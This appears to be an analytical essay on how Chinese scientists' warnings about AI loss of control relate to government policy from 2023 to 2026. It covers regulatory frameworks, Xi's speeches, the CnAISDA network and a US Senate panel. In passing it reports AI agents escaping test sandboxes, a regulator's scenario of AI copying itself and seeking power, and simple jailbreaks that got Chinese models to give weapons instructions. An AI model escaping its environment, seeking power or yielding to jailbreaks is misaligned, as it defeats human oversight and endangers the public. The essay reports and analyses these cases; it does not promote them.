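Whether a warning counts as dissent depends on government policy at the time, and in early 2023 China had very little policy on catastrophic AI risk for a scientist to contradict. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, told Colville for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024) that when Party leaders talked about AI *anquan*, they mostly meant political stability and control of online content. He recalled that people in Chinese AI policy circles sometimes raised AI safety in private, but that it had no place in mainstream policy debate.

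A scientist who said in 2023 that AI could escape human control was ahead of policy without opposing it. By the autumn of 2026, regulators had published their own account of how AI might escape, and Xi had named the danger in a public speech. Most of the warnings were likewise ahead of policy, and only the calls to pause or prohibit development clearly went against what the government was doing.

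### Speed and caution in 2024

In 2024, scientists whom leaders listened to were asking for caution while much of the government wanted to catch up with the United States. Sheehan told Colville that Andrew Yao was among the computer scientists with the most influence inside the government, and that he would not be surprised if Yao briefed people at the Politburo level. But Sheehan had not seen Yao's name on the list of Politburo lecturers, and he had only circumstantial evidence that Yao's message was reaching the top.

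The best-documented clash of the period was over censorship rather than catastrophic risk. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted strict rules for generative AI. Officials concerned with the economy and with American competition objected that China could not sacrifice its AI industry to censor language models' output. The CAC weakened the rules considerably before issuing them. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that, at about the same time, the leadership put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, in charge of coordinating AI policy. He thinks leaders no longer wanted to leave AI mainly to a regulator of online content.

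These officials were arguing with the censors, not with Yao. But the result mattered to him too, because a rule that made companies test their models for dangerous abilities would also take up the companies' time and money. A proposed national AI law had seemed to be moving quickly but then slowed down. In September 2024 Sheehan expected its text to take at least two more years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that a Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

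The advisers were divided as well. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as the solution to China's economic troubles. The sceptics worry about wasted money and lost jobs as well as safety. Scientists who feared extinction thus had allies who wanted to slow down for more ordinary reasons, and outsiders cannot easily tell whose arguments had more effect.

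### How official texts changed from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher, represented China at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sheehan doesn't treat the signature as proof that China's leaders were worried. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, so they had reason to sign even if the risk didn't worry them.

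The Third Plenum of July 2024 was more important, because the Party was addressing its own officials. At this meeting, which sets economic and social policy for the next five years, leaders called for a system to supervise and regulate AI *anquan*. They placed this in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that they meant large-scale dangers to the public, similar to industrial disasters or epidemics.

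The Party's explanations were less clear. An official guide to the decision mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu Province came closer to the scientists' concerns in a *People's Daily* article, where he or she called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The clause was a very small part of the plenum. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) presents the meeting as an attempt by Xi, frustrated with slow innovation, to speed up technological progress.

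The CAC's first AI Safety Governance Framework followed two months later, with its scenario of AI competing with humans for control. The second version, released in September 2025, added that such a system might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that experts from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to this version. The drafters proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and wanted developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the new version had brought existential risks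 into policy considerations.

The framework is not binding, and loss of control is only one of the nearly thirty risks it lists. Still, Chinese standards bodies tend to act on such documents quickly. Four months after the first version, they had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, they invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

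In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than chatbots. According to The Straits Times, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with vulnerabilities and poisoned data. This is a more everyday problem than the one Yao describes, since it would presumably include an agent deleting the wrong files, but the remedies would also help against a more dangerous system.

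### What Xi said, and when the public could read it

Xi's own remarks are harder to date, because the Party often publishes a summary of a speech first and the full text months later. In April 2025 he chaired a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

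Xi returned to the subject twice in January 2026. On 20 January he called AI "epoch-making" at the Central Party School, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. On 30 January he spoke to the Politburo about "future industries" in general. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates the official summary of that speech, in which he asks officials only to "guard against related risks".

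The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the full speech months later as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). In the same passage of the full Chinese text, Xi repeats the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, so that officials are prepared for new kinds of risk, including technology that gets out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. So for several months, a scientist who warned about loss of control was agreeing with what Xi had told the Politburo, although the public could not know it.

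In his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how humans could get along with thinking machines, according to Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). He also referred explicitly to loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

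That may be six months too late. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (The Star, 5 February 2026) reports that Xi warned Party leaders in late January that AI must not "spiral out of control". The phrase is not in the summary of the 30 January session, and the full text was not yet public, so it probably comes from the Party School speech. Arcesati could still be right if Xi used a different Chinese expression there. Either way, July was the first time he addressed the world as well as the Party.

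Arcesati doubts that Xi means the same thing by human control as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used the term more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. But Xi also distinguished between risks inherent in AI and risks that follow from its use, which she takes as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

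### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA is the clearest case of Chinese experts turning their concerns into an official, or nearly official, body. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to Bletchley, where the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced models. Several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent. At a BAAI conference in Beijing in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. After the Third Plenum, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up competing institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute.

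The people who succeeded were well connected. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and had led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. Yao brought scientific prestige, and Xue Lan brought links to the State Council. Zeng Yi had been announcing his own networks. The authorities ended up with a coalition that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, and research bodies under the industry ministry, rather than picking one winner among the competitors.

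The best founding date for CnAISDA is February 2025, when it first appeared in public at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. The plan for CnAISDA evidently existed by that September, when he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's present Chinese name. No official announcement followed for months.

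Fu wrote that the network was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, find the claim credible but could not establish what the support was or which department gave it, though they suggest the NDRC as one possibility. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

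The network does not test models, although some of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to get a place in international discussions, while the experts behind it were sincerely worried. At the launch in February 2025, the organisers circulated a document asking for early warning of AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version is equally direct. This wording was stronger than anything in the Third Plenum decision.

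Some of the network's members also try to influence Chinese companies directly. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. These are a domestic version of promises that foreign companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They are voluntary, but they apply to the companies most likely to build dangerous systems in China.

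### The same sentence in 2023 and 2026

The political meaning of a warning changed as the official texts changed. The table compares four claims with the policy at the time.

| Claim | Spring 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI must remain under human control | In one ministry's 2021 norms, without Xi's public endorsement | A principle Xi has stated himself |
| AI could copy itself, gather resources and seek power | Ahead of policy | In the regulator's framework |
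| Loss of control could threaten human survival | Ahead of policy | In an expert commentary on the regulator's website |
| Developers should stop work on superintelligence until it is safe | Against policy | Against policy |

Zeng took some risk when he talked about extinction in 2023, because nobody in China could be sure how officials would react. A professor who says in late 2026 that AI might escape human control is repeating Xi. The professor could be just as sincere, but the statement is much weaker evidence of how freely the professor can speak. For the same reason, the total number of warnings from different years is not a measure of freedom.

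Policy could also move back. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on leaders' view of how strong China's technology and economy are. If leaders decide again that China is falling behind, a warning that fits official policy today could become inconvenient.

### Did the scientists change policy?

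The order of events supports the view that the scientists influenced policy. They raised loss of control before it appeared in official texts, and several of them had access to officials. Some of the content is also similar. The IDAIS signatories in Beijing proposed red lines against AI copying itself and seeking power, and six months later the CAC's framework described AI that does both. But the drafters could have found these ideas in foreign research, as many of the scientists had.

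Singer and colleagues take the April 2025 Politburo session as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. The choice of lecturer does not support this. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* identifies him as Zheng Nanning, an engineer known for founding a competition for self-driving vehicles, not for warning about AI risk. The lecturer in January 2026, Yu Xiaohui, came from CAICT, which belongs to CnAISDA. But CAICT also works under the industry ministry, and Yu spoke about future industries, so his invitation is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence.

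Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a different explanation in DigiChina. She argues that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models were weak. Now that these models are close to the best in the world, she says, Beijing has to take the dangers more seriously and also wants foreigners to regard it as a credible leader. This explanation fits Xi's 2026 speeches well but fits the Third Plenum and the first framework poorly, because both came before DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025. After the breakthrough, leaders invited DeepSeek's chief executive to meetings and pressed for faster adoption of AI, without becoming visibly more cautious.

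Diplomatic advantage probably explains much of Bletchley, CnAISDA and the Shanghai speech. At the Shanghai conference, China also presented a new World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A country that wants to lead such a body has reason to sound responsible. But Xi's January remarks are difficult to explain as diplomacy. If he had mentioned technology out of control to impress foreigners, officials would probably not have left the phrase out of the summary that foreigners would read first. The CAC also released its second framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week.

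Foreign incidents have added to official concern, but most of the recent ones came too late to have started it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August researchers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got around the limits of a British test environment. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. By then the regulator had been writing about loss of control for two years. ChatGPT is more likely to have prompted the concern, since official interest grew after its release. But ChatGPT also led more scientists to speak out, so its effect on officials is hard to separate from theirs.

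The scientists probably influenced what official texts say about loss of control more than how much priority it gets. Similar specialists helped write the framework, so the scientists' ideas could enter it directly. Leaders decided how prominent the subject should be, and they had their own economic and diplomatic reasons.

### Fear of AI or fear of public anxiety

The leaders' fears are also uncertain. In his article on jobs, Sheehan argues that the Party has become worried both about AI-driven unemployment and about public anxiety over it. He traces much of this to Wuhan, where internet company Baidu introduced driverless taxis in 2024. A local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods, a driverless taxi then hit a pedestrian, and the argument spread across social media. Someone told Sheehan that drivers had also paralysed the service by booking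 and cancelling rides, but he found no record of it. Several people in China's AI policy community told him independently that the episode had changed official thinking.

Since then the anxiety has grown. According to Semafor, this is the first time in living memory that a new technology has made Chinese people apprehensive. In 2026 the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a headline saying that both AI and anxiety about technology must be controllable.

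Sheehan has also asked groups of about 12 influential Chinese policy people to rank seven AI risks over the next decade, including catastrophic risk. Job losses rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Catastrophic risk must have been well behind, around the time Xi warned the Politburo about technology getting out of control. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and the participants may not have given their real opinions, but the results do not suggest that Yao's fears had become the main concern of people who advise on policy.

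His evidence about public anxiety concerns jobs, so it does not show that official talk about loss of control is really about the public mood. A circuit breaker for an AI system would not ease taxi drivers' worries about losing work. Leaders can also fear loss of control for a political reason, since, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI that escapes human control would also escape the Party's control. How freely the scientists can speak will depend partly on whether officials are more afraid of the technology or of public anxiety. Officials who mainly fear the technology would want to hear the warnings and might not mind if the public heard them too. If public anxiety worries them more, they could welcome a warning in a committee room but object to the same one on the evening news.

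## The argument that the warnings are state signals

Officials who want to hear about loss of control may also want foreigners to hear about it. Some American commentators go further and treat the Chinese warnings as messages from Beijing. They rarely spell out their reasoning, but at its strongest it would go roughly like this:

1. Prominent Chinese scientists speak to foreign audiences only with the permission of institutions that answer to the party-state.
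2. Those institutions refuse permission when a speech would damage the state's interests.
3. Beijing gains from warnings about catastrophic AI risk, because its rivals may slow down and China looks responsible.
4. The warnings therefore serve as state messages.

The weak version of this conclusion is that officials approve of the warnings because they like the effect on foreigners, whatever the scientists' motives. The strong version is that officials tell the scientists what to say, or use them to mislead foreigners about a danger that Beijing doesn't take seriously itself.

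Alex Colville defends something close to the weak version in an article for the China Media Project. He accepts that some Chinese scientists may be sincere, but doubts that they can "push against the grain", and thinks that appearing concerned about safety may serve the government's wider aims. He quotes an expert commentary that accompanied a CAC safety framework. According to the commentary, the framework will "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI to expand abroad. This shows that people close to the regulator think talk of safety is useful abroad, though the commentary is about a regulator's document, not about Yao or Zeng.

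Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, comes closer to the strong version of the argument. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll quotes him as saying that Party leaders encourage "regressive socialist views" in the United States to slow the country down. Neither Lonsdale nor Stoll gives any evidence for this, and the remark is about the American left, not what Chinese scientists have said.

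### The panel on Capitol Hill

Stoll was writing about a panel that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, held at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. The speakers included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video from China. A month earlier, Sanders had proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress regulates AI, so critics saw the event as part of a campaign to slow American AI down.

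Sanders himself introduced Xue as the chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He introduced Zeng as a member of the same committee and of a United Nations advisory board. The Chinese committee works under the science ministry, which is why *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), a Townhall column by a former adviser to President Trump, calls the two men "top Chinese AI officials". This exaggerates the power of an advisory committee. The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* more accurately calls them "state-aligned figures", although it also describes them as "actual representatives of the Chinese state".

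The full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that Zeng talked much more about extinction than Xue did. Sanders asked whether the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave AI a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Zeng agreed with the warnings but gave no estimate of his own. He said "we should stop superintelligence" because nobody had a practical way to keep it safe enough. He also referred to a superintelligence statement that he, Tegmark and Xue had raised "all together". If he meant the October 2025 statement, he and Xue both supported it.

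Zeng was more hopeful than the Western speakers in some respects. He disagreed with Krueger's prediction that a superintelligence would treat people as people have treated other species, and thought it might become "super altruistic" if humans set it a better example. He said he was not against powerful AI as such. But he also argued, from the work of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, that it may be impossible to prove an AI system completely safe.

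Sanders did not ask Xue about extinction, and Xue did not volunteer an opinion on it. Xue said that international efforts to deal with AI risk were "not enough and not very effective", and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. When Sanders asked what China was doing, Xue gave much the same answer an official could have given. He described a system of principles, laws and voluntary commitments that "still has weaknesses and problems" but supports AI development "in a balanced way".

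Xue's remarks on the "race" give the signaling argument its best support. He called the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race an "inaccurate narrative." He described a global contest among companies to build the best safe and reliable model, and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together. The idea of a race dominates both American parties, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, so Beijing would benefit if Americans gave it up. Xi has also talked differently at home. According to Colville, he told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a "strategic lever" in global technological competition. But the reason Xue gave for rejecting the race narrative was that an unexpected innovation could put companies from other countries ahead, which is an ordinary argument for a scholar of technology policy.

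Neither man asked the United Nations to write rules for AI. Xue mentioned the UN's scientific panel and planned dialogues in a list of efforts that he called fragmented. Zeng mentioned the UN only because he had told the Security Council in 2023 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A Washington Post editorial nevertheless claimed that the two had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". Beijing does want the UN to have a central role, so the editorial attributed to them an official Chinese position that they had not stated.

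### What the critics objected to

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the event before it took place. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quotes a post in which Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Bessent was objecting to foreign influence over American rules, and his objection would apply even if Xue and Zeng were sincere.

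He did not object to talking to China. On 14 May, during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, he said the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. In September he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

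Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He said Americans should ask questions about child safety and lost jobs, but not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in doing so. His objection does not depend on Xue or Zeng having had instructions either. The Post's editorial, "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", also argued against Sanders's approach to cooperation.

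In a column that Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reposted, Jack Butler of The Wall Street Journal drew a parallel with Henry Wallace, a former American vice president whom the Soviets had fooled into thinking that their system worked well. Visitors can be fooled about a foreign government, as Wallace was, but nuclear war would have been dangerous whatever he thought of the Soviet Union.

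Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders answered that if Trump could meet with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet with each other. This is a fair reply to Bessent, who soon met with Chinese officials himself. It does not answer the signaling argument, because Trump knows that Xi speaks for the Chinese state, whereas Sanders presented his guests as scientists. On 11 May, Sanders cited the panel in a statement from his office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which urged the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines".

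### How Tsinghua presented the panel

A week after the event, Xue's institute at Tsinghua University published a notice that made the panel sound closer to official policy than it was. The notice called the event a "joint warning" and a "rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars", and left out Zeng's disagreement with Krueger and his demand to stop superintelligence. It also reported that the participants wanted AI governance "treated as a global public good". Nobody uses that phrase in Pekingnology's transcript, but it closely resembles one that China uses in its diplomacy.

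The institute then published Xue's answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). At the event, Xue described AI as a change that people "must learn how to cope with", but in the published text they must try their "best to learn how to embrace" it. The published text also includes a question from Sanders about geopolitical rivalry as "the big elephant in the room", which is missing from the event transcript. Xue may therefore have received the questions in advance and written out his answers, and the institute may have published his notes. If so, somebody at Tsinghua could have checked his answers before the event. But speakers often prepare for a televised panel in a second language, so this is very weak evidence of instruction.

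These texts support the weak version of the argument, at least as it applies to the university. Tsinghua was pleased with the event and used it to show foreigners that Chinese and American experts agree. The texts are poor evidence for the strong version, because if officials had written Zeng's part, the institute would have had less reason to leave out his main demand.

### Dong Ting on the contest to define AI risk

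Dong Ting's Tsinghua essay on how countries compete to define AI risk, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), gives a more theoretical reason for suspicion. Dong starts by asking why countries don't unite against AI if the threat is so serious. Their scientists and officials keep agreeing that it could threaten human survival, but the countries go back to competing as soon as the conference is over.

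Dong's explanation is that the risk itself is open to dispute. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can yet prove whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else. Each party therefore promotes the definition that suits it. The American emphasis on existential risk presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthy AI, where they can build on their experience of data protection. Companies and academic disciplines likewise emphasise the problems they know best.

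Dong applies this analysis to China too, describing its slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" as "a narrative that challenges Western dominance". If Dong is right, Tsinghua's notice about the Sanders panel deserves as much suspicion as an American laboratory's warning about superintelligence. The purpose of Dong's own essay is also open to question, since it first appeared in *China Daily*, whose readers are mostly foreign.

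The essay poses a problem for the strong version of the signaling argument, because if talk of existential risk favours American companies, it would be strange for Beijing to order Yao and Zeng to repeat it. Officials trying to win the contest Dong describes would do better to have them talk about equal access to AI and rules made at the UN. Xue did talk about access for poorer countries at the Sanders panel, which fits the Chinese definition, though some of what Zeng said fits the American one. A critic could reply that Beijing is using the American definition against American companies, because they would lose the most from a halt.

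Dong does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary. Dong writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and recommends technical research and contingency plans however people define the risks. If people stand to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but not enough reason to reject it. The same applies to the panel's American critics. Lonsdale works in defence technology and Marc Andreessen, who also criticised the panel, is a venture capitalist, so both may gain from rapid development of American AI.

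### Permission is not authorship

The first premise is largely true. Scientists at public institutions need approval for many of their dealings with foreigners, and Tsinghua's publicity makes it very unlikely that Xue spoke against his employer's wishes. But permission to give a speech does not show that the state wrote it, or even wanted it. Different institutes at Tsinghua published Dong's essay and the notice about the panel. If every permitted text were a message from the state, Beijing would be telling foreigners both that existential risk is a shared danger and that Americans use the term to their own advantage.

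The second premise is weaker. It assumes that officials pay attention to what scientists say and know which statements would harm the state. They may not have decided which ones would, especially about a technology their own advisers disagree about. Permission may then show only that officials saw no harm in a warning, which is less than the weak version requires.

### Who gains if others slow down

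The critics support the third premise mainly by arguing that an American slowdown would help China. The Dossier says that "exactly one country on earth" would benefit, and that a global prohibition could be enforced on America but not on China. The argument is serious because even a sincere call for everyone to stop would have one-sided results if only one side obeyed. But neither Xue nor Zeng asked the United States to stop alone or mentioned Sanders's data centre bill. Zeng's demand would apply to Chinese companies too, and the IDAIS statement from Shanghai asked for verifiable limits.

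Having Chinese experts call openly for a slowdown may also be a poor way to get one. Their presence gave opponents of the data centre bill a new argument, that Beijing wanted it passed. A government that hoped to slow American AI might prefer its scientists to leave the subject to Americans.

It is more plausible that China gains in reputation. Colville points out that the 2017 national AI plan put international standing first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. He also found that simple tricks could make DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max give instructions for making drugs and weapons, including anthrax. If Chinese companies neglect basic precautions while Chinese diplomats talk about safety, the diplomats' statements may be partly for show.

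There is also evidence against this argument. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, has published a framework for managing severe risks and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. Its author considers this work much less developed than American and British work, but a government that only wanted to look responsible could do so with less effort. Warnings also carry a risk for Beijing. A column in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials fear AI safety could become another excuse for restricting their country, after American export controls imposed in the name of national security.

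Even a clear benefit to the Chinese government would not prove that it intended the warnings. It may welcome Zeng's warnings without having asked for them, just as American companies may welcome a senator's hawkish speech about China that they did not write. The strong version of the argument also doesn't explain the scientists' Chinese-language warnings or Xi's January remarks to the Politburo, since a campaign to deceive foreigners would need neither.

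### What evidence of direction would look like

Direct evidence that the warnings are state signals would include a leaked instruction, a set of talking points, or testimony from a scientist who had received either. It would also include records of a ministry choosing the speakers for a foreign event and approving their texts, like those historians found for the Soviet delegates to Pugwash. Outsiders could also look for indirect signs, such as several scientists starting to use the same new phrase in the same week, or all dropping a subject just after an official complaint.

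Evidence of this kind sometimes appears in public. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a covert Chinese influence operation. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), the operators wrote their instructions in Chinese and used ChatGPT to produce English comments and cartoons blaming American data centres for rising electricity bills. They posed as Americans on social media. They also uploaded work reports on how to build convincing accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese company whose clients included provincial governments.

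| Sign of direction | Data centre campaign | Scientists' warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or internal reports | Work reports that the operators gave to ChatGPT | None known |
| False identities | Accounts posing as Americans | None; Sanders announced Xue's and Zeng's roles |
| Officials as clients | Provincial governments, probably | State employers, but no known commission for the warnings |
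| A common message | Data centres raise household bills | Disagreement about timing, causes and remedies |

The campaign gives the third premise some support, because people working for Chinese officials apparently thought it worth turning Americans against data centres. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, says that the operators worked "on behalf of Beijing". OpenAI mentions only provincial clients, not the central government. It has an interest in discrediting opposition to data centres because it depends on them, but its account is detailed and it found no sign that the campaign had created the opposition. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told The Next Web (2026) that "the debate existed already". The campaign does not appear to have been effective, according to Axios' *China-linked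 operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

None of this concerned extinction, loss of control or any of the seven scientists. The Townhall column cites a claim that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, but it does not say that any of them were Chinese. Nobody appears to have published evidence that officials directed the warnings of Yao, Xue, Zeng or the others. But officials could instruct a professor by telephone, which would leave no work reports for an American company to find.

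Zeng's demand to stop superintelligence may be a better test in future, because it goes against Chinese policy. If he dropped it soon after leaders rejected the idea, outsiders would have reason to suspect pressure. But they still could not tell whether he had received an order or had guessed that dropping it was in his interest.

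## What official media repeat and what they attack

Outsiders can see which warnings state media promote, but not what ministries tell scientists in private. Official amplification occurs when state media, ministries or leaders repeat or promote a person's words. Some forms carry much more authority than others. A report in a commercial outlet shows little more than that an editor found a speech interesting and no censor objected. An interview in *People's Daily* carries more weight, because officials across the country read the paper for guidance. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, ranks higher still, and praise from Xi Jinping ranks highest.

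But we can learn little about a warning from the high rank of an outlet or leader that leaves it out. The table lists the forms from least to most authoritative.

| Form | Example | What it repeated about severe AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news report | Andrew Yao's remarks, July 2025 | AGI is coming faster than expected, so safety governance must improve |
| State newspaper in English | Zeng Yi in the Global Times, July 2023 | AI could cause human extinction |
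| City newspaper in Chinese | Zeng in *Wen Hui Bao*, May 2023 | Companies are unprepared for the risks, and a pause would help |
| Central newspaper in Chinese | Xue Lan in *People's Daily*, July 2026 | Loss of control is the most concerning risk |
| Party theory journal | Xi's own speech in *Qiushi*, 2026 | Officials should prepare for technology getting out of control |
| Praise from a leader | Xi's letter to Yao, June 2024 | Nothing |

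The English-language paper mentions extinction, while *People's Daily* printed the milder "loss of control". Editors may soften warnings for a more official audience, but the speakers may also have said different things. Xue volunteered no opinion on extinction at the Sanders panel either, where no Chinese editor could change his words. Readers of a printed interview also can't tell what the editors cut.

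### Zeng Yi's briefing to the Security Council

Zeng's speech of 18 July 2023 is easier to check, because the full text is public. Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and had written to the UN about the meeting four days before it took place. According to the Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the president invited two outside experts to brief members. They were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. The South China Morning Post described Zeng as co-director of a Chinese-British research centre. The invitation therefore seems more likely to have been Britain's idea than Beijing's, although China could have objected.

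In *AI for the good of international peace and security*, Zeng (2023) gives two reasons why AI could cause "the extinction of humankind". In the short term, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans, and finding one may take decades.

The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under *People's Daily*, published the text on its English site the next day. MIRI quotes the extinction passage from that version, so the editors did not cut it. The passage fills one of seven paragraphs, and the editors would have liked much of the rest. For example, Zeng ends by saying that the UN "must play a central role" in governing AI, which is also China's position.

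State media already had an official speech from the same meeting to promote, in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned the Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse". *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance*, a *China Daily* report by Minlu Zhang (2023), opens with the ambassador's description of AI as a "double-edged sword". The *Global Times* could have left Zeng out, so somebody there must have thought his words useful, or at least harmless.

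The Global Times reprint did not show where Zeng's words came from. He had signed the pause letter in March and the extinction statement in May, both written by foreigners, before any state newspaper printed this speech. The paper might have published the same page if an official had commissioned the text, or if Zeng had written it alone and an editor liked it, so a newspaper reprint counted for little in the calculation with invented odds.

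### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

Xi's letter to Yao, dated 11 June 2024, is the highest-level amplification any of the seven scientists is known to have received. Some foreign writers have taken it as a sign that Xi shares Yao's fears. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, published that August, says that Xi praised Yao's "work on AI" and counts this as one of the clues to Xi's thinking.

The full Chinese text of the letter does not mention AI. Xi thanks Yao for twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and for serving his country out of patriotism. He asks Yao to keep looking for ways to train innovative people within China, encourage work across disciplines and help the country become self-reliant in science and technology.

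Yao had written to Xi first. According to *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), by the state news agency Xinhua, Yao described his research, his work training talent, and his determination to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation". The article mentions AI only in Yao's job title. Yao might have raised the dangers of AI in a part of his letter that Xinhua did not summarise, but nothing in Xi's reply suggests that he did.

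A study guide for Party officials, which Xi reportedly edited himself, is better evidence than the letter. The Economist quotes the guide as saying that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must always be controllable.

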